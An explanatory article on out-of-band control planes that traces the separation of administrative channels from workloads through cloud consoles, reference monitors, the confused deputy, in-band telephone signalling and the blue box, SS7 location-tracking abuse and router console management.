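# Out-of-band control planes: why administrative interfaces are kept apart from the systems they govern

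## What a control plane is, and what "out-of-band" means

An out-of-band control plane is a channel for administering machines that the software running on those machines cannot reach and, ideally, cannot see. Administrators use it to start and stop computers, change their settings, watch for faults and recover from failures. The idea is older than computer networks. Telephone companies used to send the tones that set up a call down the same line as the voices, and later moved them to a separate channel. Server makers add a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, to a server's main board so that an administrator can restart the server even when its operating system has crashed. More recently, designers of platforms for AI agents (language models that act through software tools) have begun to keep passwords and logs outside the environment where an agent works.

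### A rented virtual machine

Suppose a small company rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and installs a web shop on it. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer. The shop and the operating system it runs on are the workload, the general term for the software being managed. A workload can be a single program, a whole virtual machine, a container (a program packaged with the files it needs) or an AI agent.

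When a shopper loads a page, the request goes to the virtual machine and the response comes back. That traffic belongs to the data plane, the part of a system that does the work. When the owner clicks "stop" in the provider's web console, the command goes to the provider's own software, which finds the right physical computer and shuts down the virtual machine running on it. This software is the control plane. It configures, starts, stops and monitors the data plane.

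The large cloud companies make the same distinction. In Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, a customer creates a virtual machine through the control plane and then works on it through the data plane, for instance over a remote desktop connection. Microsoft's *Use the Azure SDK for Go for control plane operations* also lists starting, stopping, resizing and deleting the machine as control plane operations. According to Amazon Web Services' *Control planes and data planes*, launching a virtual machine includes finding a physical host with room, allocating network interfaces, preparing a storage volume, generating credentials and adding network access rules.

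AWS designs its data planes with fewer moving parts than its control planes, and expects them to fail less often. AWS's *Static stability* describes a further precaution: the data plane keeps its existing state when something it depends on fails. The web shop can therefore keep selling while the console is down, although its owner cannot make changes through the console.

The terms "control plane" and "data plane" come from routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane works out those rules. Network engineers often reserve "control plane" for the part that computes routes and call the part that administrators log in to the "management plane". Cloud engineers call both the "control plane". The broader cloud sense is more useful for comparing telephones, servers and clouds, and the narrower distinction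 matters only when discussing routers.

### Which band?

Control is in-band when commands travel over the same channel as the workload's own traffic, and out-of-band when they travel over a separate one. In radio and telephony, the band was a range of frequencies that a signal could lie inside or outside. Packet networks have no such band, and engineers have used "in-band" both for information inside a data packet and for separate packets that follow the same path. For this reason, *Guidelines for Characterizing the Term "OAM"* (Pignataro, Farrel and Mizrahi, 2026) recommends that internet standards drop both terms when describing operations, administration and maintenance traffic, and use more exact descriptions, such as whether the traffic follows the same path as the data and whether it gets the same treatment.

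The complaint is fair, and it applies to product labels too. A buyer who reads "out-of-band" on a data sheet still has to find out what the channel is separate from, which could be the cable, the address range, the operating system or only the login. Security guidance still uses the term. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) uses it for any alternate path that isolates management traffic from operational traffic, and covers two ways of building one.

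With physical separation, each device has a dedicated socket wired to a management network that carries only administrative traffic, and administrators' workstations connect only to that network. The NSA considers this the most secure design, but an expensive one because it requires extra network devices, cabling and servers.

Logical separation, which NSA calls virtual segmentation, leaves both kinds of traffic on the same cables and relies on configuration to keep them apart. For example, switches can sort packets into virtual networks, or management traffic can run through an encrypted tunnel. This costs less than physical separation but protects less, because machines on the ordinary network may capture management traffic, or management traffic may accidentally reach the ordinary network. NSA recommends strong encryption to limit the damage in either case.

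The public side of a cloud console can be even less separate from the systems it governs. Microsoft directs all control-plane requests for its global cloud to a single internet address. A program inside a rented virtual machine with internet access can send a request to that address as easily as the owner can. The lack of a valid credential should stop the program from shutting down machines.

### Unreachable, invisible, independent

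Designers who separate the channels are after three different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

A channel is unreachable if the workload cannot send anything to it. This protects the channel if the workload is compromised. Suppose an intruder has taken over the web shop and can run any program on its machine. If that machine has a route to a network switch's login page, the intruder can try stolen passwords on the page or attack a flaw in its software. Without a route, the intruder cannot use a stolen password from that machine.

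A channel is invisible if the workload cannot observe it. This protects against a workload that adapts to what it sees, such as a malicious program that goes quiet while administrators are looking, or an intruder who reads settings and passwords off the wire. Encryption helps by hiding what administrators send, but somebody watching the cable may still notice the traffic. Even with a separate cable, a workload can infer some control from its effects. For example, a program that was paused for an hour may find that its clock has jumped. Invisibility therefore comes in degrees. NSA treats it as a matter of leaked traffic, which is narrower than whether the workload can tell that anybody is controlling it.

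Independence means that the channel still works when the workload's network fails. The threat here is an outage or an administrator's mistake, not necessarily an attack. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)* (Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, 2021) describes why in-band management is fragile. Management traffic depends on routing tables and security rules that administrators set up through that same traffic, so one bad rule can cut off the connection needed to remove it. The paper's example comes from a US Federal Communications Commission report on an outage in which engineers saw almost at once that they had misdiagnosed the problem. They could not restore the link remotely, because their tools used the paths they had just disabled.

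The traditional remedies are a physically separate network or, in the worst case, sending a technician to the site, and both are expensive. Eckert and colleagues specify a compromise, a "virtual out-of-band channel" that shares the network's physical links but sets up its own addresses and encrypted connections. It keeps working when the rest of the network is misconfigured or not configured at all. It fails if a device loses every physical link, so it protects much better against configuration errors than against cut cables.

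An administrative connection can also be independent of the data network but exposed to outsiders. *Network Management Security Guidance at a Glance*, a US defence guide, describes routers with a port for a dial-up modem. Such a modem can work when the data network fails, but anyone who can dial it has a possible way in. The guide requires a secured modem and connection.

In all of these designs, the administrator must be able to stop, inspect and repair the workload, but the workload does not need to be able to initiate contact with the administrator's tools. *Security architecture anti-patterns*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies the same rule to the administrator's own computer under the name "browse-down". The administrator works from a clean, trusted machine and uses it to open a session on the less trusted system. Malware that takes over the less trusted system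 does not then control the administrator's machine and would have difficulty reaching it. Administering a clean system from an infected laptop reverses this arrangement, because whatever controls the laptop can control the session.

Asymmetry also concentrates power in the management network. Cisco's *Out of Band Best Practices* notes that a provider's management network connects directly to virtually all its critical devices, and calls for strict controls on it. Cisco sells network equipment and has an interest in the subject, but the point follows from the design, because an intruder who gets into the management network has the same access as an administrator.

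### Twenty workloads and four administrative ports

Keeping administrative ports off the shared network removes the direct paths that workloads would otherwise have to them. For example, a network might have 20 workloads and 4 devices, say two switches and two servers, and each device might have an administrative port that serves a login page. If the ports are on the shared network, any workload can try to connect to any port, which makes 20 × 4 = 80 direct paths. A fifth device would add 20 more.

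If the four ports and the administrator's workstation are moved to a separate management network, the workstation has four paths, one to each device, and the workloads have none. Each of the 80 earlier paths still required a password, but on any one of them a weak password or an unpatched flaw would have been enough for a break-in.

The count of zero includes only direct paths. NSA warns about services that the two networks share, above all the server that checks passwords, because a shared server becomes a "hop point" between them. If one such server is on both networks, all 20 workloads can reach it and it can reach all 4 ports, which restores the 80 routes, each now with two steps. This is still better than 80 direct routes because an intruder has to take over the server first, but doing so exposes all four devices.

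The devices are also a weak point because they connect to both networks, carrying or running the workloads on one and taking the administrator's commands on the other. An intruder who takes over one device may be able to attack the other three through the management network. Since any of the four could be the starting point, there are 4 × 3 = 12 such paths. For critical devices, the NSA suggests console management switches, which break the network protocol between a device and the management network so that a compromised device cannot use the connection to reach the others.

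### The reference monitor

Cutting paths to the controls determines who can reach them, but not how they should handle the requests that arrive. The standard ideas for handling those requests come from the security of shared computers.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked for a research plan. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had mainly tried to keep outsiders off the machine, but the panel assumed a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could write programs. A hostile cloud customer is in roughly the same position today.

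Its answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can picture the list as a grid with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. Anderson, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the underlying work to Lampson, Graham and Denning, among others. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

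- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some program may skip the check, that program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a real system failed all three requirements. On the Honeywell HIS 635, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken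 into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

An out-of-band design helps most with preventing tampering, because a workload that cannot reach the mechanism has a hard time altering it. Anderson's panel also proposed studying physically segregated machines and virtual machines as ways to isolate the security-sensitive parts of a system. Keeping the mechanism small is harder, since AWS describes control planes as complicated systems of workflows, business logic and databases, which is close to the opposite of what Anderson asked for. A control plane of that size can contain a reference monitor, but nobody could verify the whole control plane as one.

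### The confused deputy

A privileged program can also do harm when every part of it works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, where the operators had given it permission to write. The same directory held the customers' billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

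Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse to write anywhere in the system directory, since some users may have legitimate access to it. Banning only the billing file leaves the other sensitive files exposed. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

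A reference monitor does not solve the problem by itself. Checking each write against the user's rights would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, which users had no right to touch. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct any output to it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems and ordinary access-control systems are fundamentally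 different. They also gave the first formal definition, in terms of a programming language, of a program free of such attacks.

Control planes contain many deputies, programs that use their own authority to carry out other people's requests. Suppose the web shop's owner asks the provider to attach storage volume 812 to her virtual machine. The provider's software can attach any customer's volume to any machine. If it checks only its own permission to attach volume 812, and not whether she owns it, it may give her another company's disk. A separate management network would not prevent this, because her request came through the console, where customers are supposed to send requests.

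## How telephone signalling was moved off the voice line, 1922 to today

For much of the twentieth century, American telephone exchanges sent commands to one another over the same long-distance circuits that carried customers' voices. A caller who could make the right sounds could therefore operate the network. In 1976 the telephone companies began moving the commands to a separate network, which callers could not reach but which accepted commands from any connected company as legitimate.

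### Tones on the caller's circuit

A long-distance call passed through several exchanges, joined by circuits called trunks. For each trunk, the exchanges needed two kinds of signal. Supervisory signals gave the trunk's status, such as idle or in use, and address signals carried the number the caller had dialled. Early automatic exchanges sent both as direct current, as Ritchie and Menard explained in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (*Bell System Technical Journal*, 1978). The equipment that later carried many calls on one cable could not pass direct current, so engineers at AT&T's Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, used tones instead.

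A tone of 2,600 hertz, about the pitch of a high whistle, showed whether a trunk was in use. While the trunk was idle, the equipment at both ends played the tone into it. An exchange stopped its tone to take the trunk for a call and resumed it when the call ended.

Each digit was sent as a pair of tones from a set of six. Six tones make 15 pairs, enough for the ten digits and for control signals such as those that marked the start and end of a number. All six tones lay within the range of the human voice, because the circuit could carry only frequencies in that range.

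This design needed no extra circuits, and a number that arrived intact also proved that the voice path worked. But the exchange recognised a command only by its pitch, so it could not distinguish another exchange's tone from a caller's. To avoid reacting to music or conversation, the detector ignored the 2,600-hertz tone unless it was the most prominent sound on the line. Even so, some callers lost their connection by whistling into the phone, and engineers called a disconnection triggered by a customer's ordinary speech "talk-off".

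### The blue box

The blue box, a portable tone generator, exploited the same weakness to make free calls. According to *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990), users first dialled a number that cost little or nothing, such as directory assistance. When the call reached a long-distance trunk, they played the 2,600-hertz tone. The exchange at the far end acted as if the first call had ended and the trunk was free for a new one. The caller's local exchange had received no signal that the call was over, so it kept the line open. The user could then play the tones for a different number, and the far exchange would connect the call. The billing equipment recorded only the original cheap call.

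AT&T's security staff seized their first blue box in about 1962. Bell's own journal had described the single-tone system in 1954 and printed the frequencies in 1960, and an article in *Esquire* made the boxes famous in 1971. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs, who later founded Apple, were among the users. Secrecy probably would not have protected the network for long, because the tones travelled on lines that customers could listen to and record.

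Commands and conversation shared one channel, as instructions and data do in a language model's input, and the far exchange had no reliable way to tell them apart. A caller could therefore trick it into misusing its authority, as a user did with the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy".

### A data link between exchanges

Common channel signalling takes commands off the voice circuits and sends them over a separate data link, which serves a whole group of trunks and carries no callers' voices. The method is older than the tones it replaced. In their history of it, Dahlbom and Ryan describe a trial that began in 1922 on trunks between New York and Philadelphia. A mechanical distributor put the signals for 30 trunks onto one telegraph circuit, and eight of these systems served 240 trunks. Bell standardised the design in 1924, and the trunks stayed in service through the 1940s. However,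 few other routes had enough trunks to justify the expense, and the machinery was costly to maintain.

Interest in separate signalling revived in the early 1960s, when Bell was developing exchanges run by electronic processors. These processors could send each other data directly, without turning it into sounds for electromechanical equipment to decode. In May 1976 the first link of the new system, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), connected an exchange in Madison, Wisconsin, to one in Chicago.

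The links were slow by later standards, at 2,400 bits per second, but the messages were short. Each consisted of one or more 28-bit units, in which 20 bits carried information and 8 detected transmission errors. Thirteen bits in the first unit identified the trunk, enough to distinguish 8,192 trunks. A ten-digit call with full routing information took five units, or 140 bits. A link could transmit these in about 0.06 seconds, while signalling with tones took one or two seconds on each trunk.

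Suppose a customer in Madison calls somebody in Chicago. The Madison exchange picks a free trunk and sends its label and the dialled number over the data link. The Chicago exchange connects the far end of that trunk back on itself. Madison plays a test tone into the trunk and measures the tone that returns. If the level is right, Madison sends a confirmation over the data link, and Chicago can complete the connection. When the person in Chicago answers, the Chicago exchange sends another message, and Madison starts charging for the call. Further messages release the trunk after the callers hang up.

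With in-band signalling, a command that got through also showed that the voice circuit worked. A separate data link could set up a call on a dead trunk, so the exchanges had to check the voice path with a test tone on every call. They did this during the rest of the set-up to avoid adding a delay.

A single link normally carried the signals for up to 1,500 trunks, so its failure could also stop new calls on all of them. Bell's plan therefore placed two relay points in each of ten regions and connected every exchange to both relay points in its region. Either connection could carry the exchange's full load, and each had a spare. The target was no more than one interruption of over two minutes in ten years.

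These precautions, which Dahlbom and Ryan describe under the heading "Security arrangements", deal only with broken links. Other parts of the design caught errors. Check bits could reveal a message damaged by noise, and the exchanges compared unexpected messages with tables of what was reasonable at that point in a call. Neither measure could establish who had sent a message, because anyone able to write to the link could also calculate the check bits. That mattered less while telephone companies ran the exchanges at both ends and customers could not reach the link.

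### Did fraud force the change?

In the 1978 articles, fraud is a much smaller reason for AT&T's separate signalling network than in popular accounts, which say the company built it because of the blue box. Ritchie and Menard list four limitations of the old tones: slow speed, a limited range of signals, susceptibility to interference, and cost. They mention fraud only in half a sentence under interference.

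Speed comes first on their list. A call that crossed several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and signalling accounted for most of that time. They expected calls to connect in about two seconds once CCIS reached the local exchanges. For a common type of connection, with three trunks, Dahlbom and Ryan estimated a drop from about 10 seconds to 1 or 2. They attributed the largest share of that improvement to signalling, though electronic exchanges also contributed.

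The tones could convey very little beyond the status of the trunk and the dialled number, and almost nothing during a call, which held back new products. CCIS could pass the caller's number to a distant exchange, which could then give some calls a special ring, or query a database to check the details of a credit-card call. CCIS also saved money, because the old system needed tone equipment at both ends of every voice circuit.

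In a third article in the issue, Bohacek, Kalro and Tomko explain that Bell's first objective in choosing which exchanges to convert was to maximise net savings on switching equipment. Bell planned to convert about 30 of its older long-distance exchanges each year from 1977 to 1979, and Ritchie and Menard expected CCIS to cover about 80 percent of the trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985. Dahlbom and Ryan claimed that the system would eliminate fraudulent manipulation, but only when every part of the network used it. Under the 1985 forecast, about a fifth of the trunks between long-distance exchanges would still have been outside the system.

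International planning followed a similar course. In the early 1960s, telephone administrations were preparing an undersea cable standard, Signalling System No. 5, which sent its tones in-band. Some engineers had reservations about it and pressed for a successor. Dahlbom and Ryan's list of the major reservations covers delays, slow signalling and the small number of signals available, but not fraud. The successor, System No. 6, used a separate data link and was closely related to CCIS.

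Flory's account fits this chronology. He calls common channel signalling the permanent solution to the blue box, but says telephone companies had rejected it in the 1950s as too costly and difficult. Electronic switching later changed the costs. AT&T's engineers had some reason to play down fraud in a company journal, and Ritchie and Menard give no figure for the losses. Fraud may well have helped to justify the spending in the 1970s, but it does not explain why work on the method restarted or the order in which Bell converted its exchanges.

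### A thousand trusted operators

Signalling System No. 7, usually called SS7, replaced System No. 6 and became an international standard in 1980. It remains in use on 2G and 3G mobile networks, where it helps authenticate handsets, connect calls and deliver text messages. It also supports roaming, the use of a phone on another operator's network.

Roaming requires operators to exchange messages about where customers are. If a Dutch customer travels to Kenya, for example, her home operator has to know which network is serving her phone before it can deliver a call. If someone with no legitimate reason can send such messages, the network may reveal her location to them or send her texts to the wrong place.

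SS7 was designed for operators "who were assumed to be trustworthy", according to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security*, a 2025 decision by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The protocol has no built-in way to authenticate the source of a message, detect changes to it or encrypt its contents. A message that appears to come from a legitimate operator can therefore get an answer no matter who sent it.

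The assumption became harder to justify as the network grew. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, counts more than a thousand mobile operators. If each could send messages to all the others, there would be around a million sender-receiver pairs, and each operator would depend on the honesty and competence of all the others. Other businesses also have access, including bulk text-message companies and services that check whether a phone number is valid. Some resell that access to their own customers.

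Some operators opened the SS7 network further by leasing their addresses on it, which are mobile numbers called Global Titles, to other companies. The companies often used them for ordinary purposes, such as running a small mobile brand on a larger company's network. Ofcom found 85 leasing arrangements with 75 companies for addresses beginning with +44, the code for the UK and the Crown Dependencies. Messages sent from a leased address appeared to the receiving network to come from the operator that owned the address. In some arrangements, the messages bypassed that operator's own network, so its staff could not inspect them directly.

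Phone users still had no access to the signalling network, so they could no longer control an exchange with a blue box. But a company that leased an address on the network could send messages to operators around the world.

### Tracking and theft

By 2008, researchers had described ways to track phones through SS7. Public demonstrations in 2014 brought the problem to wider attention by showing that someone with access to the signalling network could follow a phone's movements from almost anywhere in the world. The press reported a success rate of about 70 percent. Such access could also allow eavesdropping on calls.

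Unexpected signalling messages could disrupt a network even when no one was spying. In February 2016, unusual SS7 signalling from another European operator destabilised about 30 percent of the network of Telenor, Norway's largest mobile operator. Engineers had designed the separate signalling network to survive broken links, but this did not protect operators from disruptive messages sent over it.

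In May 2017 the German operator O2 Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used weaknesses in SS7 to take money from bank accounts. The banks sent codes to customers' phones as a second check alongside the password, and the thieves intercepted the codes. The banks had in effect made the security of their accounts depend on a signalling network they did not control.

Ofcom counts physical harm among the risks of tracking. It cites an investigation in which Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, linked leased addresses to the extraction of location data from a Mexican journalist's phone. The journalist was murdered the next day. The timing alone does not prove that the killers used the data.

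### Bans, firewalls and an unused remedy

Ofcom banned new leases of +44 addresses on 22 April 2025. Existing leases had to end by 22 April 2026, but companies making two especially difficult technical changes had until 22 October. Voluntary industry rules and some lessors' own controls had not stopped the abuse.

Part of Ofcom's evidence came from Enea, a company that sells signalling firewalls, which filter messages as they enter an operator's network. Enea linked thousands of +44 addresses to malicious activity between January 2020 and February 2024. It ranked +44 third in the world for suspicious messages, although that count included some harmless messages from badly configured equipment. Enea has a commercial interest in the problem, but the NCSC also told Ofcom it knew of +44 addresses used to track people and intercept login codes.

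Ofcom compared Enea's examples with the information it had collected from operators. About 40 percent of the addresses came from three companies known to lease them out. About 30 percent belonged to four operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease any. Another 25 percent used numbers that Ofcom had withdrawn, often after an operator went out of business. A ban on leasing could not deal with this group, so Ofcom also strengthened its rules against addresses made from unallocated numbers.

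Firewalls can block types of message that no foreign operator should send, but not every type that spies use, because roaming and other legitimate services use some of the same ones. Attackers also spread their messages over several addresses to make the pattern harder to see.

National rules still leave surveillance campaigns able to use signalling addresses from other countries. Miller and Lange traced two campaigns that used addresses from operators in many countries, and linked one to more than 15,700 attempts to locate phones since October 2022. One of its addresses came from a Swedish provider's number range. The Citizen Lab had identified that address as a frequent source of tracking in 2023, yet over 1,700 further attacks came from it between October 2023 and April 2025.

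Even with detailed records, Miller and Lange could not conclude that the operators named in the traffic had taken part. The Israeli operator 019Mobile denied involvement and suggested that somebody might have impersonated it, as Dag and Dincel reported in *Israeli telecommunications infrastructure used to track people in over 10 countries* (2026). Such a denial is hard to confirm or disprove from the messages alone because they are not authenticated.

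In March 2024, the United States Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on measures to prevent location tracking through the signalling network. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, responded that surveillance companies had built espionage tools that exploited weaknesses in SS7, and that such tools also enabled fraud. EPIC also spent two years seeking a government assessment of the protocol's security under freedom-of-information law, and received a redacted copy.

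Newer networks already have a technical remedy in Diameter, the protocol for 4G and most 5G roaming, which supports encryption and authentication between operators. Miller and Lange found that operators largely didn't use these protections and still relied on mutual trust. Moving a customer to 4G may not remove the older risk either, because some phones register with both 4G and an older network so that they can switch between them.

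Separation kept subscribers away from the controls, but operators still needed to authenticate the other companies that could reach those controls. Authentication would make it much harder for an outsider to impersonate an operator or use an abandoned address. A company with a valid lease, though, might authenticate and then ask for the location of someone it had no legitimate business with. So the receiving operator would also have to decide whether the sender was entitled to that information, which is the kind of check Anderson's reference monitor makes.

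Authentication would also not stop an intruder who had taken over an operator's own equipment, because other operators would have good reason to accept authenticated messages from a partner's equipment. In November 2026 Enea described a group it calls SilentAir, which had taken over equipment at mobile operators in Asia. The group intercepted calls and messages, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers, according to Kovacs (2026) in *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*. The messages included login codes, as Daws reported in *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (2026).

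British operators have told the government that they will stop offering 2G and 3G services by 2033 at the latest. Ofcom expects them to keep their SS7 connections after that, because their customers will still travel to countries where the older networks are running.

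## Separate management networks for routers and servers, 1980s to 2020

Telephone companies moved the commands that set up calls onto a separate network. Internet routers still exchange the equivalent messages, which they use to work out where to send traffic, over the same links as customers' packets. Internet providers instead separated the administrator's access, the connection an engineer uses to log in to a router or server, change its settings and restart it. In network engineers' terms, they moved the management plane out of band and left the control plane in-band.

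### Serial ports, modems and console servers

Routers and servers traditionally have a console port, a socket for a serial cable that carries plain text. An engineer who connects a terminal to it gets a command line, even if the device has no working network connection. In *Operational Security Requirements for Large Internet Service Provider (ISP) IP Network Infrastructure*, Jones (2004) strongly recommended the usual type of port, RS-232, which had by then been in use for more than 30 years. His main reason was its simplicity. RS-232 is only a hardware specification, whereas an Ethernet connection might depend on a correctly configured network interface, operating system, internet software and web server, any of which might have failed.

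A serial cable reaches only a short distance, so engineers attached modems to console ports at remote sites and dialled in over the telephone network. Sites with many devices used a console server, also called a terminal server, which was a small computer with a row of serial ports, each wired to the console of one device. Engineers logged in to it over a network or telephone line and chose a device.

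A serial line running at 9,600 bits per second, a common console speed, is fast enough for typing commands, but sending a 30-megabyte software file over it takes nearly nine hours.

Console servers also weakened a protection that had depended on physical access. Some routers allow password recovery only through the console port, which is reasonable if only people allowed into the locked equipment room can reach it. Jones warned that once a console server connects that port to a network, a remote intruder might use password recovery to reconfigure the router completely.

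### Logging in over the production network

In-band management needs no extra equipment because a router already has an address on the network it serves, so an engineer can log in from anywhere on that network. Jones says its advantage is lower cost, since the operator doesn't pay for additional interfaces or lines. He also accepts that in-band management is sometimes the only option.

Some engineers also disliked the work of running a second network. Cooper, Donelan, Antonov and colleagues debated the question on a mailing list for network operators in *Telco's write best practices for packet switching networks* (2002). Cooper, a security engineer at the provider Genuity, noted that most internet providers had modems and terminal servers but could choose between in-band and out-of-band management, while telephone companies until recently could not. Cooper saw growing pressure to move internet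 management out of band, and complained that managing two networks was a burden and reduced flexibility.

One reply argued that separate channels can make a network easier to disrupt. Destroying a few signalling points in the telephone network stops many calls, but internet control messages can get through as long as some physical connection survives. This argument applies better to signalling than to administrative access because, as the reply acknowledged, a router keeps routing when nobody can reach its console. Losing the management network delays repairs but does not itself stop service. The writer wanted both kinds of access, equally well secured.

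Antonov thought the debate combined several aims: keeping intruders out, preventing customers' traffic from crowding out control messages, providing another route when the main routing fails, and surviving a physical break. For the routers' own messages, he preferred reserved capacity and a packet format that outsiders could not send across the network. He opposed building separate networks for those messages but considered a dedicated network for console access much more useful.

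Jones listed several weaknesses of in-band management. Heavy traffic can fill a customer line and leave the device unmanageable. Anyone who can send packets to the router can try to log in. An attack on a software bug can disable the public interfaces while the serial console keeps working. Jones considered interception less likely, because it would typically require a significant compromise of the routing system. But Donelan recalled that people had stolen passwords on the backbone of BARRNet, a regional network in California. One remedy was to remove general-purpose computers, which could record passing traffic, from the local networks that held the core routers.

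In-band management remained common despite these risks. In *What about X.805?*, a 2005 mailing-list discussion, Donald Smith of the telephone company Qwest wrote that out-of-band management was a good idea but many internet providers managed their networks in-band.

### Telephone standards: the TMN and X.805

Telephone companies had a formal design for a separate management network by 1988. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, called it the Telecommunications Management Network (TMN). ITU's *Principles for a telecommunications management network* (2000) is a later edition of the standard. SimpleWeb's *Introduction to TMN* quotes the standard's definition of TMN as "conceptually a separate network" that connects to the telephone network at several points. Exchanges and transmission equipment use it to send management data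 to the computers that monitor and configure them, and staff read the results at workstations.

Separate management networks were meant to stop trouble on the public network from spreading to the tools needed to fix it. ITU's *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2003) also describes a separate network as relatively easy to secure, because only authorised administrators have access and only valid management traffic should appear on it. Newer networks sometimes carried management and customer traffic together to save money, which gave many users a possible path to the controls.

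ATIS's *Operations, Administration, Maintenance, and Provisioning Security Requirements for the Public Telecommunications Network* (2008), an American industry standard first issued in 2003, makes the same argument in nearly the same words. ITU based some of its own standards on this one, so their agreement is not independent evidence. ATIS describes threats to a separate management network as "completely isolated" from malicious activity among users. But it warns that malicious software on one device may use the secure management links to attack others, so the isolation lasts only until an intruder takes over a device on both networks.

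The word "conceptually" allows for shared cables. In the 2002 debate, Antonov said that telephone companies' out-of-band channels usually ran over the same wires as their other traffic. Such a channel could keep customers away from the controls, but it would fail along with the other traffic if someone cut the cable.

In October 2003 the ITU approved Recommendation X.805, *Security architecture for systems providing end-to-end communications*. It divides network activity into three planes. The end-user plane covers customers' access and data, the control plane covers the signalling that sets up communications, and the management plane covers operating, maintaining and configuring the network. X.805 also divides the network into three layers: infrastructure such as routers and cables, services such as leased lines, and applications such as email.

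Three planes and three layers make nine combinations. For each one, the designer considers eight kinds of protection, making 72 checks in all: access control, authentication, confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy, proof of who did what, and assurance that information flows only between authorised endpoints. For infrastructure management, for example, the access control check covers who may configure a router. The designer checks every combination because the weaknesses differ from one to another. A company might encrypt its customers' email well but let engineers send router passwords unencrypted.

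X.805 is a method of analysis, and its planes apply whether or not their traffic shares a cable. A separate network satisfies only some of X.805's 72 checks. For instance, it does little to establish which of several administrators changed a setting.

### What Jones asked of router makers

Jones edited RFC 3871, his set of requirements for large internet providers to use when buying equipment. It is an informational document, not an internet standard. He graded each requirement as something a device must, should or may do.

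His firmest out-of-band requirements concern the console. A device must allow complete configuration through a console that works independently of the parts that forward packets and compute routes. It must also have a published way to reset the console's communication settings, so that an engineer who doesn't know the current ones does not have to guess them in an emergency. The console must work with a basic terminal and no special software.

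Jones also asks for a fallback login that does not need the network. Routers often send passwords to a central server for checking, so a console is of little use if the router cannot reach that server and rejects every login. A local account on the router solves the problem but gives intruders another account to attack. Jones lets each operator decide whether a router should accept a local password or refuse all logins when the server does not respond.

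Jones treats a separate network port for management as optional. A router that has one must not forward traffic between that port and its ordinary ports, since that would join the two networks. He notes that such a port still depends on the router's operating system and internet software, so it is less reliable than a serial line in a serious failure.

The document treats the out-of-band network as secure and its traffic as not needing encryption, but still advises encrypting it as a second line of defence. Sixteen years later, the NSA recommended encrypting all management traffic.

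### Practice at large providers

*Current Operational Security Practices in Internet Service Provider Environments* (Kaeo, 2007; RFC 4778) reports a survey of the people responsible for securing large providers' networks and sets no requirements. Most of the providers preferred out-of-band management, and they always provided console access that way. An engineer used SSH, an encrypted login protocol, to reach a terminal server at the site and opened sessions on the devices from there.

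If the network was down, the engineer could dial in, often through a modem that encrypted the connection, required a one-time password, or hung up and called the engineer back.

Central servers checked logins and recorded every command. Providers often used physically separate servers for out-of-band and in-band access. Filters on the devices accepted management connections from only a small set of addresses. Every large provider Kaeo interviewed had disabled web-based management.

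For emergencies, providers often kept a single local account on each device, usually with the highest privileges. The password was usually the same on every device. Only a few key people knew it, and the provider changed it every two or three months and whenever one of them left. Such an account meets Jones's request for a fallback login, but anyone who learned the shared password and could reach the devices might control them all.

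While Kaeo was drafting her survey, Smith commented that many providers managed their equipment in-band. Kaeo's findings look more favorable, but both may be right, because Kaeo interviewed large providers, which could more easily afford a second network.

### The NSA's design of 2020

By September 2020 the NSA was recommending an out-of-band design to network owners in general, and US agencies repeated the advice after the telecom intrusions of 2024. Its most secure version is the physically separate network, with a dedicated management port on each of the two switches and two servers in the earlier example. (On a server, this may be the port of its management processor.)

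Each device also has an access list, a set of rules for which addresses and protocols it accepts. Only administrators are supposed to be able to reach this network, but NSA includes the list to limit the damage from a configuration mistake. If a technician plugs a management port into the wrong switch, a workload may gain a route to the login page, but the access list should still refuse the connection. The recommended lists permit a few encrypted protocols and deny everything else.

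Administrators work from dedicated, fully patched computers connected only to the management network. The NSA recommends at least two, so that administrators still have access if one fails. If a computer were attached to both networks, malicious software from an email or website could reach all four devices through it.

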